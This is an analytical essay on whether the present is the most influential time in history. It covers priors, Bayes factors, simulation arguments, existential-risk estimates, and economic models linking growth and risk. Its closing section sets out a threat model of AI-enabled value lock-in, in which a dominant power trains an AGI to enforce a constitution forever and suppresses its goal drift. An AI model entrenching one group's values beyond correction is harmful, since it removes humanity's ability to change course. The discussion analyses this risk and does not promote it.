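The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising the probability that we live at the most influential time from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires a factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a factor of around 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The arguments that we live at the most influential time are informal, concern events that have not happened, and have had little criticism from outsiders. MacAskill cannot see why they should count as evidence three million times as strong as such a trial.

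Sometimes a little evidence is enough to establish something very improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet you believe what you see when someone deals one. But if the cards came out in perfect order, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when another explanation that isn't wildly improbable would make the same observation likely. For the claim that we live at the most influential time, the other explanation is that we have reasoned badly. Events around us are more vivid than those of the distant past or future, and people who want the world to take extinction more seriously, as he does, have a motive to believe that the risk is high. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he adds that people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technology, including trains and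 bicycles.

In that post he also estimates how strong the evidence is. If we were at the most influential time, we would almost certainly see evidence that appeared to show it. If we were not, he guesses that we would still have a 1 percent chance of seeing such evidence, the rate you would expect if one of the past hundred centuries had misled its inhabitants in this way. The evidence is therefore about 100 times as likely if we are at the most influential time, which raises his prior from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

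He calls the 1 percent conservative, and his list of times that might have seemed decisive runs from Moses to the two world wars. If ten of the past hundred centuries were false alarms of this kind, the factor is only 10 and the result is 1 in 10,000. But nobody during the Reformation could point to a weapon that might kill everyone. If we count only evidence of that kind, there have been fewer false alarms and the factor is higher.

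A commenter observed that people also make the opposite mistake of failing to notice that their own time is important. Lucretius in Rome, and Isaac Newton about 1,800 years later, both noticed rapid progress but explained it away by saying the world, or humanity, was young and still catching up. MacAskill replied that this doesn't strengthen the case that we live at an unusually important time, because if people at important times often fail to notice, then noticing is slightly weaker evidence of an important time than he had assumed.

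In the post, he put the final probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, and said the range felt made up and unstable. His later chapter gives no figure, which *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* regrets. The omission matters because his two starting probabilities, 1 in 100 million and one in a million trillion, differ by a factor of ten billion. He also accepts that our small population and fast economic growth should move the estimate a long way from either one. If he is that unsure where to start, he cannot be confident that the probability is still low after such a large adjustment.

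### Short futures and long ones

Mogensen objects that MacAskill tests a different claim from the one Parfit and Sagan made. MacAskill's claim assumes a vast future, whereas Parfit and Sagan thought the present important because humanity might not have one. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we would also know that humanity will survive, so preventing extinction would not be urgent.

One could instead assume only that the expected number of future people is vast, but this changes the calculation. If N is the number of people, the correct prior for being the most influential person is the expected value of 1/N. This can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N when a small N is reasonably likely. Suppose that a host has invited either 5 guests or 995, with equal probability, so that the expected number is 500. Your chance of being the guest the host most admires is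 1 in 5 at the small party and 1 in 995 at the large one, which averages about 10 percent, rather than 1 in 500.

Mogensen applies this to a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are, 1 in 7,700 of them will be among the million most influential people from now on, so the overall probability for someone alive today is at least 10 percent of that, or 1 in 77,000. This is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion, and raising it to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600 instead of many trillions.

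But almost all of the increase comes from the case in which humanity dies out. If we have a trillion trillion descendants, the prior is still one in a million trillion. Being among the million most influential people in the last generation also means little by itself, because that generation would include such people even if an asteroid that no one could deflect were about to kill everyone.

William Kiely had made a similar point about centuries in the comments on the 2019 post. If there is a 1 percent risk of extinction in each of the next thousand centuries, and we average over all possible lengths of the future, the prior that the coming century is the most influential one left is about 4.65 percent. Another commenter noted the same weakness, that short futures which nobody can change get a high score. MacAskill accepted that he had averaged wrongly, but replied that longtermists should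 care about worlds with many people, because being influential matters far more there, and that the prior in those worlds is tiny.

Kiely gives the best reply in the discussion to the base-rate argument. Whether the future is long may depend on what people do now. Suppose people face a danger they could remove, and humanity would almost certainly survive for billions of years if they did. If they fail, few people will ever have lived, even though they could have made that number large. MacAskill sets aside worlds where few people ever live, so he leaves out everyone who had such an opportunity and wasted it. Yet under his own definition a wasted opportunity counts in full, as it did for the person who could have discouraged Hitler.

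A defender of the argument could respond that if people can remove the danger, they will sometimes succeed, and will then be among the most influential of a trillion trillion people. The self-sampling assumption makes that almost impossible, the defender could add, so we should doubt that a removable danger exists. But this reasoning would let us reject findings about the physical world merely by counting people who have not been born. If virologists reported a new pathogen with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and a vaccine that would stop it, we would have to be nearly certain that they were wrong about either the pathogen or the vaccine.

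Toby Ord objected similarly in the thread that MacAskill's method proves too much because it almost rules out extinction or permanent lock-in next century. He compared it to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment, in which a philosopher tells physicists not to bother with an experiment because he has already worked out which theory is right by counting observers.

### A prior that favours early times

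Ord mainly disagreed with the uniform prior, which gives every century, or every person, the same chance of being the most influential. He argued that when a period has no known end, the probability should shrink for later centuries. Early centuries also have a higher chance because extinction or lock-in would prevent any later event of the same kind.

He suggested starting from Laplace's law of succession, which a note by Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) describes as a simple heuristic for events that have never happened. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance of occurring in every period, and all values of this chance are equally likely at the start. After n periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). The same calculation applies to the urn that begins with one red and one black ball, where n black draws in a row leave one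 red ball among n + 2.

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If it has not yet had a decisive event, Laplace's law of succession gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance of one this century. Ord prefers a variant that gives half that, but he would measure time by the number of lives, not years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so on his measure the next century is closer to a twentieth of human history. That makes the chance about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent on his variant, and he thinks the evidence easily raises it above 10 percent.

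MacAskill replied that Ord had changed the question, since the chance of a lock-in event this century differs from the chance that we are the people best placed to affect it. Laplace's law gives strange results for the second question. The first person ever to live would have to put her chance of being the strongest person in history at 50 percent, even if she knew that billions would follow. The probabilities also fail to add up to 1. For three people, the chances of being the most influential are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to 3/4, although one of the three must be the most influential.

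He also complained that the answer depends on when you start counting. If we count centuries from the first *Homo sapiens*, the chance is about 1 in 2,000, but if we count from the start of farming, some 10,000 years ago, it is about 1 in 100. Lastly, there are too many possible events to give each the same chance. If we gave lock-in of fascist values, of Kantian values and of each kind of utilitarian values the same chance as lock-in in general, we could make some lock-in this century look almost certain by listing enough of them.

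Ord conceded several of these points. He would not use the law for superlatives such as strength, and he would need other information to decide how likely each kind of event is. He also admitted that, with time measured in centuries, the law gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the event. But he thought he needed only a weaker claim, that MacAskill cannot dismiss the evidence in advance if the prior shrinks over time at all quickly. Someone who gives Ord's prior even a 10 percent weight gets a combined prior of at least about 0.5 percent.

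That figure depends on when you assign the weight. Suppose you gave Ord's prior 10 percent before learning anything about history, and 90 percent to the view that decisive events practically never happen. Under Ord's prior, even measured in lives, we had only about a 5 percent chance of getting this far without a decisive event, so the prior's weight should have fallen to about half a percent. The chance of a decisive event this century is then about 1 in 4,000. When a commenter raised this problem, Ord agreed that it might lessen or remove the effect.

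The uniform prior has a poor record too. One commenter noted that it would have made people very unlikely to reach the Moon within the species' first million years. Another pointed out that the first time something happens may follow a different pattern from the time it peaks. For example, the first year in which anyone is called Steve probably comes earlier than the year with the most Steves.

Carl Shulman gave more concrete reasons to favour early times. If the world has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of settling into a permanent state, including extinction, there is less than a 1 percent chance that anything will be left to decide after 5,000 years. If the population also keeps growing, each unit of resources becomes a smaller share of the total. Affecting who settles other galaxies might be as decisive as anything today, but with billions of times as many people, one person's contribution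 would be tiny. Shulman thought it quite plausible that an extra altruist could have done more about long-run risks in 1960 than now, because so few people were working on them then.

MacAskill called these arguments powerful, but replied that a small population cannot make up for complete ignorance. If people will have no idea how to improve the long-run future until they have computers the size of solar systems, the most influential time will come then, even if the population is large. In his chapter, he also leaves out the chance that an early event will prevent later ones, on the grounds that economic models of when to give already include it in the discount rate. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* calls this odd, since the chapter otherwise hardly uses such a model. Whether we call the problem low influence or a high discount rate makes no difference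 to a donor, because money saved for a time when everything is already settled does no good.

### Might we be in a simulation?

The 2019 post contains another argument, which MacAskill left out of the chapter. If our descendants run detailed simulations of their past, they will probably be most interested in the times when their future was decided, much as historians write more about the industrial revolution than about Indonesia in the fourth century. The more decisive our time appears, the more likely it is that we are in one of these simulations. If we are, preventing extinction would matter much less, because whoever runs the simulation could start another.

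In one commenter's example, the prior probabilities are 0.1 percent that we live at the most influential time, 10 percent that we are in a simulation, and 1 percent that people have come up with convincing but mistaken arguments. The example assumes that each of these would certainly make our time look decisive, and that nothing else would. Once we see that our time looks decisive, we divide each probability by their total, 11.1 percent. This gives a 90 percent chance of a simulation, a 9 percent chance of mistaken arguments, and a less than 1 percent chance that we live at the most influential time.

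The example depends mainly on the 10 percent prior chance of a simulation. If that chance is only 1 in 10,000, the same method gives 90 percent to mistaken arguments, 9 percent to the claim and about 1 percent to simulation. One software engineer in the thread thought the prior was extraordinarily low and said nobody knows whether such simulations are possible. MacAskill was reluctant to conclude that we are in a simulation when a more ordinary explanation, such as weak arguments, was available.

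Shulman replied that simulations do not take away the influence of the original people. In his example, people at the real hinge affect 10^60 future lives and their descendants simulate them 10^50 times, while people at an ordinary time affect 10^55 lives and appear in 10^42 simulations. Even 10^50 simulated lives are negligible beside 10^60 future lives, so he thought the originals' influence should still dominate the decision.

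Whether that is right depends on how you count the effects of a choice. If you are equally likely to be the original or any of the copies, and you count only what your own act causes, you can expect to affect 10^10 lives (10^60 divided by 10^50) if your time looks decisive and 10^13 if it looks ordinary. The ordinary time is then a thousand times better. But if you assume that the original and all the copies will choose as you do, and you count what the whole group achieves, the decisive time is 100,000 times better.

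One commenter argued for the second method, which gives the same answer as coordinating everybody's choices in advance. Another observed that even under the first method, a 90 percent chance of being simulated makes preventing extinction only about ten times less valuable, which hardly matters if its estimated value was astronomical to begin with.

### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on priors, is that comparable people have become more influential over time, mainly because they have known more and had better opportunities. We should expect knowledge and opportunities to keep improving, so the people we could pass our resources to will probably be more influential than we are.

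The comparison with 1600 is the easiest. A well-educated European at that time held moral views that we now reject, and believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw. Few of us would want such a person to spend money on the distant future instead of leaving the money to us. MacAskill admits that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear, since people then could have known about some of the risks from new technology. But scientists developed the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s, the field of population ethics dates from Parfit's 1984 book, and researchers have learned only recently how successful deep learning, the method behind modern AI, can be.

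He expects the next generations to look back on us in the same way. We still lack a good theory of how to value tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and we know little about how well civilisation would recover from a disaster or how to forecast more than a few years ahead. He doesn't think this justifies waiting for ever, because learning will eventually slow down and each delay leaves less of the future to influence.

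The recent part of the trend is weaker than it looks. In the 2019 post, MacAskill wrote that an altruist a few decades ago would not have thought of risks from AI or engineered pathogens. Shulman answered that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers had discussed AI disasters when the field began, and that people already worried about biological weapons in the early twentieth century. MacAskill agreed that his statement was at least too strong and probably wrong. If Shulman is also right about 1960, influence may have fallen since then.

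Mogensen points out that MacAskill says little about whether people in 1600, for example, were more influential than people before them. Most of the supposed trend in influence is a comparison between us and everyone before us. At least 100 billion people have lived, so under the self-sampling assumption, the chance that we are among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill still accepts, based on informal historical evidence, that we are unusually influential compared with people in the past. It is hard to see why the same kind of evidence could not also support a comparison with people in the future.

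Mogensen's objections to the definition of influence, about whose beliefs count and whether to compare spending with investment, also apply to this argument. Changing values are another problem. Someone in Victorian Britain who cared only about Victorian values would not have wanted to leave decisions to us, because we would spend the money on other things. MacAskill expects future people to understand better what is good, but he accepts that this appeal to moral progress is weaker for people who think values are merely preferences.

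The most serious limitation is that a rising trend cannot show when something will end it. People who believe in value lock-in can agree that knowledge has grown for four centuries and will keep growing, but they think a single event will soon decide the outcome, after which further knowledge will come too late. Suppose people a century from now will use money three times as well as we do. If there is a 50 percent chance that everything is fixed before then, waiting is still better, with an expected value of 1.5 against 1 for spending now. If the chance is 80 percent, the expected value of waiting falls to 0.6. The history of knowledge helps us estimate the threefold improvement, but it is almost no help in estimating the chance of being too late.

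### The next thousand years

Whether people a million years from now will be more influential matters to a donor only if the donor's money can reach them. Gregory Lewis made this point in the comments on the post, so MacAskill considers the narrower claim that we are among the very most influential people of the next 1,000 years. He does not rule out savings lasting longer than that, and even a small chance of this could matter a great deal because the savings might grow into a significant fraction of the world's wealth. But he agrees that the narrower claim is more relevant to a donor's decision and much more plausible at the outset.

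The table shows how much the result depends on the choice of claim. The first three rows use figures from the arguments above, and the last two assume that 100 billion people live in the next ten centuries and that each century is equally likely to be the most influential.

| Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| We are in the top million of a trillion trillion people | 1 in a million trillion | About 100,000 trillion |
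| We are in the top million of 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million | About 11 million |
| We are in the top million from now on, with a 10% chance that we are the last generation | 1 in 77,000 | About 8,600 |
| We are in the top million of the next 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | About 11,000 |
| This is the most influential of the next ten centuries | 1 in 10 | 1 |

The last two rows cover the same thousand years but differ by a factor of 10,000, because a claim about the top million people is much narrower than a claim about a century. MacAskill prefers to ask about people, since most people in any century cannot do much about the long-run future. But someone deciding whether to give now already knows they have money and have heard of these problems, and they would leave the money to someone similar rather than to a random member of a later population. The comparison between centuries is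 therefore more useful for them. A donor choosing between this decade and the next 99, however, would start from a probability of 1 in 100.

MacAskill argues that the restricted claim is still unlikely, and in one respect harder to support. We live on a single planet and our economy is growing fast. These may be reasons to think that the coming centuries matter more than those in the distant future, but they apply about equally to any time in the next few centuries. He also argues that settling for the restricted claim doesn't help people who share Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's view of AI, because on that view we are at the most important time ever.

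A commenter on the post suggested that even a small chance of living at a decisive time might be a reason to act. If this decade appears to have a 1 percent chance of being decisive, and we don't expect the chance to look that high again for a thousand years, perhaps we should drop everything else. MacAskill agreed that this would follow, but found it hard to imagine being confident that the chance would be much lower in all of the next 99 decades.

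If we start with a 1 in 10 chance that this is the most influential of the next ten centuries, evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 would raise that to one in two. Two independent trials of the kind MacAskill describes would together provide evidence that strong. But the evidence would have to favour this century over the next nine. If humanity will be in danger until it settles other planets, and that takes 500 years, the danger alone is no reason to think the twenty-first century more influential than the twenty-third. Good grounds for expecting AGI to determine the outcome by 2060, rather than just at some point in the next thousand years, would be evidence of the right kind.

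## Is this a period of unusual danger?

The present is unusual in two easily observed ways: everyone lives on one planet, and the world economy is growing too fast for the growth to last. MacAskill accepts both as fairly strong evidence that people today are unusually influential.

### One planet and rapid growth

If people ever settle other stars, almost everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilisation spread across many planets. Until then, one disaster could reach everybody. The world's total wealth is tiny compared with what it might become, so a given sum is a larger share of it now than it would be then. People can also communicate with almost anyone else almost instantly. A message to the nearest star would take four years to arrive, and one across the galaxy would take about 100,000 years.

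MacAskill gives most weight to the small size of today's civilisation. He thinks living on several planets might make people only slightly safer, since large asteroids rarely hit the Earth and many mammals survived the one that killed the dinosaurs. Specialists in existential risk worry more about hostile AI, and killing everyone on two planets would not be much harder for it than killing everyone on one. MacAskill adds that people may live mainly on Earth for tens of thousands of years. Even if they then spread through the solar system, one group could influence everybody, because light crosses the asteroid belt in an hour.

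The argument from growth is that the world economy can't keep growing at its current rate of about 3.5 percent a year for more than a few thousand years. Even at 2 percent, 10,000 years of growth would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. The present is therefore a rare period of fast growth. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are most likely to come across one when they are inventing things quickly.

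MacAskill considers this the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential. Someone who thinks the most influential time has even a 10 percent chance of falling in a period of fast growth should think it has at least a 10 percent chance of falling within the 10,000 years around us. That is an enormous increase on a prior of one in a million trillion, but it does not favour any particular century. If the 10 percent is spread evenly over those 100 centuries, ours has a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is the bottom of the range MacAskill gave in 2019.

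Rapid change may also make longtermists less effective. In a stable world, they could fund projects that take centuries to succeed, which few others would support. Such plans are much less reliable when nobody can predict what technology will exist in fifty years.

### How high is the risk?

The best-known estimate is from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. Ord attributed almost two thirds of that risk to AI with the wrong goals. He put the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand, and the risk from all natural disasters together at about one in ten thousand.

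Past natural disasters and the survival of other mammals provide some evidence about the natural part of the risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate from this evidence that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century. Nobody can estimate the risks from new technology in this way, because there is no record of similar civilisations to count. Ord's figure of one in six therefore expresses how strongly he believes a catastrophe will happen, after weighing the arguments about each danger. It assumes that people will make serious efforts to reduce the risks. If they carry on as they are, he thinks the risk is about twice as high.

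In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised the risk of nuclear war. His view of pandemics was mixed, since COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but sped up vaccine development. *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, an interview with him in The Generalist, still gives the total existential risk as roughly one in six.

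Other estimates vary widely. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 19 percent, but people who attend such conferences probably worry more than most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median answers to the same question were 6 percent among specialists and 1 percent among superforecasters. Ord's figure also includes catastrophes that people survive, which explains a little of the difference between his estimate and the tournament's.

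### When high risk weakens the case for reducing it

It seems obvious that the higher the risk of extinction, the more valuable it is to reduce it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that this is often false. He begins with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, humanity has the same chance r of dying out in each one, and nothing of value happens after extinction. People who survive this century get its value, then a 1 − r chance of the next century's value, and so on. Surviving is therefore worth

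1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r centuries

which is five centuries if the risk is 20 percent. Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × 1/r = f centuries

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, a gain of a tenth of a century. Cutting it from 2 to 1.8 percent adds only a fifth of a point, but to the chance of a future worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century. For equal cuts in percentage points, the gain is smaller when the risk is higher. A cut of a tenth of a point is worth half a century when the risk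 is 0.2 percent, and a hundredth of that when it is 20 percent.

The donor in the earlier example, whose million dollars lowered the risk by one in a billion, expected to save 100,000 lives because the calculation assumed that humanity would last a million years if it survived this century. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, humanity would last only five more centuries on average, which amounts to 50 billion lives, and the donation would save 50. Spending the same money on malaria nets would save 250. If the risk stays at the superforecasters' 1 percent, the donation would save 1,000.

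Reducing the risk does far more good if the danger ends. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later one. Surviving this century then leads to an expected 10,000 more, so cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains f × 0.2 × 10,000, or 2,000 × f centuries. That is 2,000 times the earlier gain, and the donor again saves 100,000 lives.

The danger also has to end fairly soon and leave very little risk behind. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent. The first row applies Thorstad's formula to a danger that ends with this century, and the other rows give his own figures.

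| Centuries of danger, including this one | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend but can expect a long life if they survive it. That person should do a great deal to improve their odds. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

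In this model, it hardly matters which dangerous century people make safer. If the danger lasts five centuries, cutting the risk by a tenth in the fourth has almost the same expected value as cutting it by a tenth now, because humanity has to get through all five.

Other changes to the model help less. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries when the risk is 20 percent and almost 50,000 when it is 0.2 percent. High risk therefore reduces the value of the cut even more than before. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, starting from 20 percent, is worth only five ninths of a century.

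All these figures depend on knowing how the risk will change. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it will fall to 0.01 percent after this century, and a 90 percent chance that it will stay at 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is then worth about 20 centuries, 200 times as much as under constant risk. As with Tarsney's cancellation rates, the favourable case accounts for almost all of the average. Its contribution is negligible only if we give it a probability well below 1 in 2,000. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest against people who rely on high risk alone, and much weaker against anyone who thinks there is a reasonable chance that the danger will end soon.

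### Space and wisdom

Thorstad considers three reasons why the period of danger might end, leaving aside the possibility that advanced AI will end it. One is that people will settle space. Sagan believed that every civilisation that survives must eventually do so, and Elon Musk cites survival as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars. Thorstad replies that settling other planets mainly protects people from natural disasters, which make up less than a thousandth of the total risk Ord estimates. He thinks an AI in control of the Earth could probably defeat a few colonists on Mars too, and that a pathogen able to kill everyone here would probably reach them. Settlers around distant stars might have years of warning, but nobody will live there until many thousands of years from now.

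How much space settlements protect humanity depends on whether a single event could destroy them all. Suppose there are six, each with an independent 20 percent chance of dying out in a given century, and survivors can always resettle the empty ones. The chance of losing all six in the same century is 0.006 percent. But if one percentage point of the risk comes from something that would destroy every settlement, the chance of losing them all cannot fall below 1 percent, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth at most two centuries of human survival. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's view of space but agrees that dealing with particular risks one at a time will not solve the problem. He suspects that humanity will not survive in the long run without "a real game-changer".

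Another hope is that people will become wiser. Sagan thought the danger came from gaining power faster than wisdom, and Ord suggests that humanity will mature as a person does, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk by so much. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population united with all the others, its government would look after 20 times as many people, but a fall in risk from 20 to 0.01 percent is a factor of 2,000. Governments could also give more weight to future generations, but voters might well reject a government much more patient than they were.

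The comparison between 20 and 2,000 is not quite fair, because a risk need not fall in proportion to governments' concern about it. Where people can ban something cheaply and check that others obey, a little more concern may be enough, as it was with CFCs. But engineered pathogens and AI look much harder to control than CFCs, so Thorstad is right to ask for details.

### Can growth make people safer?

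The most detailed argument that the danger will end comes from economics. Some kinds of pollution follow an environmental Kuznets curve, increasing as a country industrialises, then decreasing once people are rich enough to value clean air over more goods. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk could follow a similar curve. In his model, workers produce either consumption goods, which increase the risk, or safety, which reduces it. As people get richer, extra consumption improves their lives less and they have more to lose, so they move workers into producing safety. Aschenbrenner allowed that this might fail if a larger economy greatly increases the risk and research quickly becomes less productive.

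Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments that the danger will end, but objects that the largest risks come from technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. And the model assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, whereas each country would prefer others to pay for everyone's safety.

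Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since built a new model around technology, which they believe avoids Thorstad's criticisms of the earlier one. In its simplest version, the risk in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. Each level of technology adds an amount of risk equal to

yearly risk at that level × years spent at that level

so faster progress reduces the total by shortening the time spent at each level. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage with a risk of 0.2 percent a year, and that this will take a century at the present speed. The chance of a catastrophe on the way is 18 percent. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last 50 years and the chance would be 9.5 percent. If progress stopped in the middle of the stage, the danger would continue every year until a catastrophe happened.

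This assumes that more advanced technology eventually makes the world safer. To explain why it might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the risk:

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

If people give up a fixed share of possible consumption for safety, better technology makes the world more dangerous. The best policy balances the benefit of consuming a little more against the extra risk to the future. The benefit of a 1 percent increase in consumption, C, is proportional to C^(1−γ), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is above 1, the value of the future levels off as consumption grows, so the yearly risk that people accept must eventually fall in proportion to C^(1−γ). If γ is 1.5, a society that becomes 100 times richer accepts a tenth of the yearly risk. If γ is 1 or less, the risk does not fall fast enough, and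 a catastrophe is eventually certain.

In a simulation with γ at 1.5, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year now, rises for another 25 years or so and then declines. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The settings were chosen to produce today's risk and the date of the peak, so the simulation is not a forecast of when the danger will end. The risk eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, which means it takes about 170 years to halve. Long-term survival is still possible because the risk keeps falling at that rate, so its total over all future years is limited.

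The benefit of faster growth depends on safety measures keeping up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies and tools improve on a fixed timetable. Speeding up other technology then brings the dangers forward but not the protection, and can reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised the related problem that countries may pay for dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could stop people from spending more on safety as the danger grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe policy failure could reverse their result if it lasted long enough.

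Faster progress may not reduce the risk of catastrophe if the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than from having it. If each invention carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, making the same inventions faster or slower doesn't change the total risk, although stopping altogether would reduce it.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies this distinction to AI. Slowing development prolongs the danger from models already in use, and the extra time is useful only if researchers learn how to make the next step safer. One scenario adopts the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The chance falls to 8 percent if a company first devotes itself to safety research and then resumes development. That result requires the research to be productive enough to keep both the monthly risk and the delay within set limits, and nobody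 has measured how productive it is.

In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. Much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from the stricter rules that richer societies choose, so they do not consider the result an argument against regulating dangerous technology.

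## Could advanced AI make early choices permanent?

Besides the danger of extinction, the other main reason for thinking the present decisive is that values could be locked in. People who worry about this mostly have in mind the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Their argument has three premises:

1. Rulers and movements have lost control of the future because people die, successors want other things, institutions drift, and rivals or new technology intervene.
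2. Advanced AI could remove each of these causes or greatly weaken it.
3. Some of the people able to use AI in this way will want to.

If all three are true, the values that powerful people or AI systems hold when AGI arrives could last as long as civilisation.

### Why control has not lasted

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep things as they were forever. Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* lists reasons why they couldn't. They died, new generations replaced the old, governments could not monitor most activity, and changes in climate or resources upset their plans. Many elected governments did not want to keep things as they were, because voters expected them to improve people's lives. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove all these sources of change, but he is less sure that it could remove the threat of attack from other societies.

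Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives examples of such outside pressure. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Japan suppressed guns almost completely until an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

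It is less clear how much each cause matters. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. On that estimate, stopping ageing would not be enough, and AI would have to remove several causes at once.

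### An AI that enforces a constitution

Suppose that one country, alliance or world government dominates everyone else after AGI arrives, and wants to keep a constitution in force for ever. MacAskill summarises what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could do:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it, for example by making all military and police robots obey the constitution.
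3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. Restart the original AGI whenever necessary to check that newer systems, which learn and change, still follow the constitution.

He compares the last step to letting the US Supreme Court ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant. Nobody can ask a written law questions, or find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a technology they never imagined. An AGI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with a constitution's founders could answer such questions long after they died.

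Digital information can be preserved for a very long time because it consists of separate symbols, which a computer can copy exactly and compare. Suppose each copy of a symbol has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted each day, and every night a computer resets all the copies to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that a majority are wrong on a given day is about three in a million. With 21 copies, a file of ten trillion binary digits, enough to store a large present-day AI model, would have about a 1 in 800,000 chance of containing a single error after a million years. Real storage is far more reliable than this, and error-correcting codes need much less duplication.

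The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre would corrupt everything in it at once, so the copies must be far apart. Finnveden and colleagues think only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all. An asteroid or supervolcano threatens people mainly because dust can block the sun for years, and AI systems with nuclear power could survive that.

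A stored constitution has no effect unless someone acts on it. Nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, which is how to make sure that an advanced AI pursues the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. The AI need not be more intelligent than people, and its values need only be close to those of its makers. It can also be slow and expensive to check, because a dominant power can ban faster rivals.

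The AI must also keep its goals as it learns. Error correction can't ensure this, because a computer can work perfectly while new experience changes the AI's goals. The institution could put hard decisions to a vote among fresh copies of the original AI, each given a different account of the situation. Less experienced copies could supervise those that need long experience. If some argument kept changing the AI systems' views, the institution could forbid them to consider it. At the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology, but a civilisation that did so too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

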